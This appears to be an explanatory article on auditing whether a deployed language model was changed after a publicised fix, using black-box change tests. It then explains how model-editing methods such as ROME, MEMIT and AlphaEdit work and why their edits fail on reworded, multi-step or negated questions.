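If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the distance is 0.12. As with log probabilities, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups to see how often chance would produce a distance that large.

The test found a median of 77.4 per cent of the changes Gao and colleagues made, including storing the weights less precisely and adding a hidden watermark to the text. They then used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and concluded that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

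In one experiment especially relevant to fixes, they trained a Llama model on programming examples and tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. So a model's text on one subject can reveal training on an unrelated one, though the method did poorly on the much smaller changes in TinyChange.

Later tests improve on this in different ways. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's replies with those of a reference model running on the tester's own computer. This test can't be used on closed models such as ChatGPT's, because nobody outside the company has a copy.

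#### Questions on a knife edge

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The model should then always choose the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same reply every time. On the tied prompts, tiny variations in the arithmetic determine which token is chosen, so the reply varies. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie.

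The tester finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get mixed replies. The researchers then collected 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and three replies to each for every later check. If two replies to a prompt are still exactly tied, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so seeing no variation in the replies to any of them is good evidence of a change.

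On an expanded version of TinyChange, the new method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 but cost $67. The new method's AUC was 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected users of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Outside confirmation like this is rare, but the change it confirmed was very large.

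The method may not work on reasoning models. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token. The unofficial guide to OpenAI's API also says that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 don't let users set the temperature. Forum users reported that some of these models accepted a setting of zero, but one user suspected that OpenAI was ignoring it.

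#### Pick a number

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model picks certain options more often than others. The method involves asking five such questions 50 times each and comparing the counts with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the model the service claims to provide. A chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, gives a result for each question, and a formula combines the five results.

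The researchers tested this method on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and could nearly always tell one from another. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But they tested only complete replacements of one model with another, so it isn't clear whether the method would detect a little extra training.

They used only APIs, but a person could type the same 250 questions into an app in an afternoon, at the pace Wang and colleagues used for their app tests. This is one of the few change tests that someone could try on ChatGPT itself, if they had collected answers from the app before the fix.

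### Changes that have nothing to do with the weights

All these tests detect changes in output, and the weights are only one possible cause. Miao and colleagues checked this by keeping the model the same and changing its settings. When they gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long, neutral introduction, the test classified it as a different model every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing as the same model at least 69 per cent of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. Miao and colleagues conclude that their test can't distinguish a new model from an added tool, a web search or some other change in the service.

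Hardware and software faults can also look like a change of weights. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues. A tester might reasonably have mistaken the bugs for a new model, and the repair for another. Changes to system prompts are common too. The same paper lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update.

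A negative result is also uncertain. The model may have changed too little for the test to detect, or the provider may be hiding the change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise the prompt "x" and keep giving the old response to it. This would take a lot of effort for a failure as minor as a miscounted letter, and it would embarrass the provider if discovered. A tester who is worried about it can use other short prompts, which work almost as well.

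### Combining a change test with a retest

A change test can't show whether a fault is gone, and a retest can't show where a fix was made. Together they can rule out some explanations. This table assumes that the tester has run a change test on the API and retested the fault in both the API and the app:

| Change detected in the API? | Fault in the API | Fault in the app | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
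| No | Still there | Gone | An instruction, tool or filter in the app |
| No | Gone | Gone | A layer that acts only on certain questions, or a very small change to the weights |
| Yes | Gone | Gone | Retraining, a new model or a new hidden prompt |
| Yes | Still there | Still there | An unrelated update, or a fix that didn't work |

The first row gives the best evidence of a patch, provided that the app and the API use the same model.

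In the second row, the API no longer shows the fault, but its response to "x" hasn't changed. A filter or router that reacts only to letter-counting questions could explain this. Ordinary retraining is less likely, because it usually affects unrelated prompts too.

A detected change does not show whether the failure was fixed. It might come from thorough retraining, from training on the viral question alone, or from a new hidden prompt. Nezhurina and colleagues changed a Llama model's weights by training it on variations of one family puzzle, but it still failed a version with a slightly different structure. Only retesting with new questions that test the same weakness can distinguish a patch like that from a real fix.

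A change in the same week as the announcement might also be a coincidence, but that is fairly unlikely. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year in their first live study, or about a 1.7 per cent chance in any given week. Smaller changes are probably more common, since the study's strict threshold would have missed them.

For the strawberry fix, a tester could have asked "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" to pick numbers and colours a few days before OpenAI's post and again a few days after. On the same dates, they could have checked its answers for "strawberry" and "cranberry". Suppose "strawberry" went from wrong to right while "cranberry" stayed wrong. If the number and colour picks had also shifted, narrow training or a new hidden prompt could explain the change. If they hadn't, a rule for that one question would be more likely.

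That last inference depends on training having side effects that a test can detect. A developer could try to change only the few weights that affect one answer. The better this worked, the less the model's other outputs would change, and the more the fix would look from outside like a filter.

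## How does model editing change a fact in the weights?

Model editing changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour without retraining the model. The clearest example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how language models store facts and described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). On their project page, they also give fixing mistakes as a reason for the work.

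There is no public evidence that a developer has used ROME or a similar method on a viral failure. ROME is still worth understanding because anyone can inspect every step, from the wrong answer to the individual weights that change.

ROME works on facts that have a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object.

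### Finding where a model recalls a fact

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token in the prompt. The states pass through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state, so attention has to carry information about the Space Needle from its name to the end of the prompt.

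Meng and colleagues looked for the states that matter most with a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally, and the researchers record every state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 per cent to 0.1.
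3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the calculation then continues as usual.

If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

The researchers repeated this for every token and layer, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, got right. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

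Meng and colleagues then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the name, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. They restored about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of any single layer made almost no difference. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

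These are averages, and some facts don't follow the pattern. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name. When it recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

### Writing a new answer into one layer

The feed-forward part of a layer ends with a table of weights, W. It multiplies an incoming list of numbers, the key k, to produce an outgoing list, the value v:

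v = W × k

ROME treats each key in this table as identifying a subject and each value as holding the model's information about that subject. The edit changes W in three steps so that it returns a new value for one key.

To choose the key, the researchers run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name. They read the key at the last token of the name in each text and average the results to get k∗. Varying the texts makes the edit less dependent on what comes before the name.

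**Choose the value.** Before changing any weights, they search for a value, v∗, that makes the model give the new answer when v∗ replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises values that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

**Change the table.** The new table is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

where

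Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The top of the fraction is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value W now returns. C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The whole change is one column multiplied by one row. Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

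The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. Let K hold the existing keys and V their values, with C = KKᵀ. If training has made W map the keys to their values as closely as possible, then WC = VKᵀ. The new table W′ should also do this, but it must return exactly v∗ for k∗. Solving for W′ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The condition W′k∗ = v∗ then determines Λ.

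#### An example with two numbers

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The subject's key is k∗ = (1, 0), so the layer currently returns (1, 0). The edit should make it return the new value, v∗ = (0, 1).

The difference is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The bottom of the fraction is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives a new table with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its effect depends on the key:

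| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change received |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), fairly close to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |

The nearby key receives 0.8 of the change because its overlap with k∗ is 0.8. This is useful if the key comes from a rewording of the edited question, which should also get the new answer, but harmful if it belongs to a similar building whose location was already right. The change is the same in both cases because it depends only on the overlap between the keys.

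C partly protects keys that the layer sees often. If the key (0.8, 0.6) counted nine extra times in C, its share of the change would fall from 0.8 to about 0.19. But the key (0, 1), which the edit didn't affect before, would then receive about −1.02 times the change, because protecting one key exposes another when there are only two dimensions. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so there is much more room, though rarely enough for the edit to avoid overlapping with any other key.

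A single ROME edit might therefore change even the response to the test prompt "x", though perhaps by less than that response normally varies between requests.

#### Why the name alone can trigger the edit

GPT models process text from left to right, so the state at the end of a name can't depend on the words that follow. The key therefore leaves out the relation, even though the relation is part of the fact. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key, and the edited layer returns v∗ for both.

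This helps with reworded questions, because most of them keep the subject's name. But the new value also enters the calculation when someone asks about the subject's architect or height. The model keeps those answers only if v∗ still encodes them or other layers supply them. The penalty used in the search for v∗ covers one general phrase about the subject, not each of its other properties.

A prompt that describes the building without naming it produces a different key, which may not trigger the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edit also works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they start from different subjects.

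### Four ways to score an edit

Write f for the model before the edit and f′ for the model after it. Let xₑ be the prompt used to make the edit and yₑ the new answer. Researchers usually score an edit by the share of test inputs that meet each of these conditions, which *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) sets out in similar form:

| Metric | Test inputs | Condition for success |
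|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edit's own prompt, xₑ | f′(xₑ) = yₑ |
| Generalization | Rewordings x of that prompt | f′(x) = yₑ |
| Locality | Unrelated prompts x | f′(x) = f(x) |
| Portability | Questions x whose answers depend on the edited fact | f′(x) = the answer that follows from yₑ |

Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and locality "specificity". Locality measures only whether unrelated answers stay the same, so one that was wrong before the edit should still be wrong afterwards.

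*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced portability tests because earlier tests mostly reworded the relation and kept the same description of the subject. The new tests replace the subject's description, reverse the relation, or require one further step of reasoning. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, gives an example of a further step, in which a model edited to name a new US president should also give the new president's party.

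All four metrics are designed for correcting one wrong fact, so they can fit a viral failure poorly. Suppose a developer edited a model to say that "strawberry" has three r's. Generalization would cover rewordings of the strawberry question, and a portability question might be whether "strawberry" has more r's than "carrot". But "cranberry" is a different subject, so it would normally fall under locality, which requires the model's answer to stay the same. An edit could therefore score perfectly on all four metrics while the model still miscounts the r's in "cranberry". The metrics fit the car wash failure even less well, since it has no single wrong object to replace.

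### How well ROME scores

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a collection of factual questions that often serves as a benchmark for model editing. They used 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a rewording and an unrelated question, and compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trained one layer of the model on the new fact until it gave the right answer. Constrained fine-tuning did the same but limited how far the weights could move. The scores for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

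| zsRE | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

On this benchmark, locality is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly, so the ideal score after editing is close to the original 24.2 per cent. Every method scored close to that, but Meng and colleagues warn that this test hardly detects damage. Its unrelated questions cover a huge range of subjects, whereas an edit is most likely to affect answers about subjects similar to the edited one.

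They therefore built a harder benchmark, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. The statements are false because the model initially gives the true answer a much higher probability, so a successful edit is unlikely to come from something it had already learned. In one example, which Hase and colleagues reproduce, the edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. The reworded prompt puts irrelevant text before the question. A neighbouring prompt is about Ripollès, a district that is in Spain, so its location should stay the same after the edit.

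CounterFact compares two probabilities. An edit succeeds on its own prompt or a rewording if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. It passes the locality test if the true answer remains more likely for a neighbouring subject. GPT-2 XL scored as follows on 7,500 records:

| CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
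| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All three methods were nearly perfect on the edit's own prompt, so that score alone didn't distinguish them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the edit carried over to most rewordings but also changed the answers for many neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning left the answers for most neighbours unchanged but failed on about half of the rewordings. ROME did well on both rewordings and neighbours. The gap in locality was even wider on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, where ROME scored 78.9 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning scored 10.3 per cent.

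The fine-tuned versions that ROME beat were each trained on one statement, with changes to only one layer. A developer would probably use many examples and mix in other material to protect the model's existing abilities, and the results don't show whether ROME would beat that kind of training.

The scoring is also lenient, because the new answer has to beat only the old one and may still be less likely than some third answer. The size of its lead over the old answer is more informative. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit's own prompt but by 62.7 on rewordings. So the edit usually carried over to rewordings, but more weakly.

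The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, the model continued a sentence about a favourite scientist by crediting Curie with the first vaccine. After constrained fine-tuning, it wrote about radium and radon again. The ROME edit also didn't change the model's answer for another physicist, Robert Millikan, whose field it had already wrongly given as astronomy.

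Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, covering 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but tended to rate it as somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency score had not shown.

Meng and colleagues didn't test portability as later researchers define it, and later tests found many edits that failed outside the tested wording.

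### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time, and the damage builds up with repeated edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000, its efficacy, generalization and locality on CounterFact were all about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The paper introduces MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers, six in GPT-J. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J scored 98.9 per cent for efficacy, 88.6 for generalization and 73.7 for locality. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of the same calculation. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows a small error so that it can balance many new facts against the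 old ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, added a step that removes any part of an edit that would affect a chosen set of existing keys. In the two-number example, protecting (0, 1) would leave only the direction (1, 0) free for edits, and protecting (0.8, 0.6) as well would leave no free direction. Real layers have more than enough free directions, but the protection is approximate because AlphaEdit estimates the existing keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats directions that they barely use as free. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent for efficacy and 67.9 for locality on CounterFact, against 65.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. The unedited model's locality was 89.5, so even AlphaEdit disturbed many neighbouring facts.

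Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same scores as the original paper for efficacy, generalization and locality. But the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even after the researchers replaced faulty text-generation code. They couldn't tell whether the edits or another software fault caused this. Either way, a model can pass these three tests and still write incoherent text, because the tests measure only the probabilities of a few words.

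They also found that AlphaEdit failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers have a different structure. In the four models they tested with more edits, efficacy fell to about 49 per cent after 5,000 edits, although GPT-J's score had unexpectedly recovered by 10,000. A developer could still make one edit in response to one viral failure, but these results would matter to a developer who responded to every embarrassing screenshot that way for years.

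### Does an edit correct the fact at its source?

Causal tracing and ROME together suggest that a developer could fix a wrong fact by finding where the model stores it and correcting it there. Meng and colleagues had some evidence for this. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects.

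If an edit works by correcting the stored fact, it should work better in layers where tracing finds more of that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that the strongest effect was often outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. They then edited each fact at several layers.

The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

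ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already had. Some of these gave much more varied results, and tracing still explained at most about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did. It didn't help even with erasing facts, where knowing the location would seem most useful.

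They suggest this happens because an edit can override a fact without replacing it. Each layer adds to a token's state, so a strong enough addition in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. ROME's formula fits this idea because it completely replaces the old value in the layer it edits but leaves the weights in all other layers unchanged. If some of those layers also help the model recall the old answer, they can still do so after the edit.

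This weakens the claim that editing corrects a fact at its source, because a successful edit is no longer evidence that the developer found the source. Tracing shows which states carry information about an answer, but not where changing the weights would alter that answer. The edit could still be useful, but even though it changes the weights, it might work much like an instruction in the system prompt, by outweighing a fault that remains in the model.

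Hase and colleagues present overriding as a hypothesis, and they didn't show that the old fact always survives. They used short English prompts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, so current models may behave differently.

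## Why do edited facts fail outside the tested wording?

Hase and colleagues suspect that an edit outweighs an old fact instead of replacing it. If so, the edit should work on prompts like the one used to make it and fail on others. Researchers have since tried many kinds of prompt on edited models. In the mildest tests, they ask the edited question and let the model answer normally. In harsher ones, they ask about facts that depend on the edit, add the word "not", or mention the old answer first.

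Most of these studies test the three methods from the previous section. ROME changes one fact in one layer, MEMIT changes many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds protection for existing facts.

### The same question, answered normally

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built the QAEdit test from 19,249 general-knowledge questions. They used it to correct a model's real errors, which is closer to fixing a viral failure than inserting the false statements in CounterFact. They made single edits to Llama 2 7B with six methods, then asked the edited question again. Such edits succeed about 96 per cent of the time under the scoring that earlier studies used, but the average was 38.5 per cent when the model had to answer as it would for a user.

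That average covers very different methods. Fine-tuning scored 61 per cent, ROME 59 and MEMIT 55, while GRACE, which stores corrections in an added component, scored 1. Every method scored much lower than it usually does. The main reason was the change in scoring rather than the new questions, since the same change on CounterFact lowered the average across three models from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent.

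One cause is a testing practice called teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer so far at every step. In normal use, a model continues from what it has already written, so a wrong start usually makes the rest wrong. One QAEdit question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If the model would have begun with "Carlos", the tester still puts in "Horacio" and checks whether "Coppola" comes next. The model can then get half marks for an answer it would never have given.

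Teacher forcing inflates a model's score because it supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Given "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used teacher forcing to score an unedited Llama 3 8B on questions it had answered wrongly. The model still got 37.6 per cent of the tokens right.

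Customary scoring also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything that goes wrong afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each practice on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions. In this table, each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The scores are percentages:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
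| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| No cut-off | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Removing the cut-off made the biggest difference. With ROME, at least 23 per cent of the answers were correct up to the cut-off but wrong as a whole. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked about April Fools' Day, another gave the right date, 1 April, and then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

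Many of the failures in the other 61.5 per cent of cases were new mistakes, not the old one coming back. A user would still see a bad answer, but someone checking only for the old mistake might report that the fix had worked.

Like *Mirage*, *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found poor results on real errors. Most editing methods had limited success when tested on more than 6,000 false answers from language models.

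### Questions instead of statements

Researchers usually make an edit with a statement for the model to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", but users are more likely to ask a question or give an instruction. Words before a subject's name can change its key, the numbers ROME and MEMIT use to identify it. "Tell me which city the Space Needle is in" therefore produces a slightly different key from the statement.

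Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that this small difference can defeat an edit that changes several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. Both facts share a key, so the edited layer can return only one value for them, and that value has to produce both new answers. A method called MEMIT-Merge searches for such a value. Its edits work when the prompt repeats the edited statements, but less well when the prompt is an instruction. These are the efficacy scores on instruction-style prompts, in per cent:

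| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 87.3 |

The first row shows why a test needs an unedited model for comparison. AlphaEdit scored 34.3 per cent on Llama, only 12 points more than the unedited model. On paraphrases, MEMIT-Merge scored 52.8 per cent on Qwen, just 14 points more than the unedited model's 38.7.

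To find the cause, the researchers added random noise to the new value until the model's accuracy dropped below 90 per cent. This took noise of about size 93 when they had edited one fact about a subject, but only about 23 when they had edited several. Turning the statement into a question or instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26, slightly more than the limit for several edits.

Part of that shift occurs because C, the table in ROME's formula that protects frequently used keys, also magnifies small differences between wordings. Replacing C with a neutral table reduced the shift from 26 to 17.

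The paper's own method, RoSE, makes that replacement and also searches for the new value using several forms of each prompt. Locality hardly changed on the Qwen model, going from 64.3 to 63.3 per cent. But RoSE has to edit all the facts about a subject together, so it wouldn't suit a developer who corrects the number of r's in "strawberry" one month and the number of a's the next.

### Facts that follow from the edit

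Correcting one fact often means that others should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for these further changes. One of its examples adds a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the family of the musician Prince, and illustrates six kinds of follow-up question.

They compared ROME with a much simpler approach that leaves the weights alone and puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question to state the new fact. The table shows the average accuracy of LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, on edits to popular subjects, in per cent:

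| What the question tests | Example | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| A further step from the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| A step that leads to the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 100 | 100 |
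| Other correct answers | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Nicholas Carminowe? | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the prompt used to make them, and only follow-up questions for which the model had known the relevant facts before the edit. The low scores therefore come from the edits rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

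The last row shows damage that CounterFact's locality test can miss, because the test covers similar subjects but not other facts about the edited subject. After the edit, the model correctly answered only about a fifth of the unrelated questions about popular subjects that it could answer before.

The researchers also examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA. The old answer came back in only about 20 per cent of them. In 45 per cent the model gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. A tester who looked only for the old mistake would again have missed most of the failures.

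These models are old, and ROME's average score rose with model size, from 345 million weights up to 20 billion, so edits may work better in larger models. But edits about popular subjects did much worse than edits about obscure ones on tests of logical consequences. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent with randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent with popular ones. Viral failures mostly involve familiar things, so fixing them may be more like editing facts about popular subjects.

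#### When a question needs two facts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, looked more closely at questions that combine two facts. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model has to recall that the building is the Burj Khalifa and then recall where the Burj Khalifa is. They used ROME to change either the first fact or the second in GPT-J, then tested each fact separately and both together:

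| Fact changed | Edited fact alone | Other fact alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Second | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |

If combining the facts took no extra skill, and errors on the two were independent, the figures in the last column would be about 84 and 60 per cent. Some of the shortfall may be because GPT-J, a model from 2021, is bad at two-step questions. But that doesn't explain why changing the second fact worked so much worse than changing the first.

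He and colleagues explain this by the order of the model's layers. The question never mentions the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to work out the name in its early layers before it can recall the location. If the new location is stored in an early layer, the calculation may have passed that layer before the name is available. As this explanation predicts, changing the second fact worked better in a later layer, though still only 10 per cent of the time.

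One proposed remedy is to write the same edit into several layers. With six layers, the average score on two-step questions rose from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. But locality on CounterFact, which measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and the model's writing became much more repetitive.

The researchers had told GPT-J to answer without showing intermediate steps. A reasoning model might do better by writing "Burj Khalifa" first and then recalling the edited location from the name, but reasoning can also undo an edit. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. A single ROME edit raised its score on the edited questions from 3 to only 36 per cent. In the cases they examined, the edited model often started with the right word but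 returned to outdated information as it reasoned, and it sometimes made up an explanation to keep its reasoning consistent.

### Adding the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried an even simpler change, adding "not" to the prompt. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actor Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't do so when the prompt ends in "is not".

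They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from each of four datasets, using nine methods. They also asked the model whether the new fact was true or false. The results for MEMIT were:

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

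On Multi-CounterFact, when the prompt ruled out the new answer, the model still gave it more than two thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit may only link the name "Darrieux" to the word "English", largely regardless of the words in between. That fits how these methods work, since the key doesn't include anything after the name.

On Wiki-CounterFact, the model usually wrote something other than the new answer after "is not", which is why the figure there was only 6.2 per cent. But it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 80.3 per cent of cases, so the low figure doesn't show that it understood the negation.

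A more basic weakness of the negation results is that they cover only edited models. An unedited model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", simply because it handles negated sentences badly. If it did this 70 per cent of the time, the edited fact would be behaving like one learned in training. Without the unedited model's rate, we can't tell how much of the 69.4 per cent is due to editing.

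A reversed version of the experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers edited the model with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, then asked what it is. After MEMIT edits of this kind on Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the denied answer 81.5 per cent of the time. An unedited model would rarely give those answers, because the dataset consists of unlikely false statements. So using MEMIT to teach a model that "strawberry" does not have two r's might make the model more likely to say "two".

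#### True or false?

The true-or-false test is probably fairer, because users ask such questions and each one has a clear answer. Accuracy on it was far below efficacy on most datasets. The gap was even larger with Qwen2.5 7B, where MEMIT scored 93.4 per cent for efficacy on Multi-CounterFact but only 37.3 per cent when the model had to judge the same facts as true or false.

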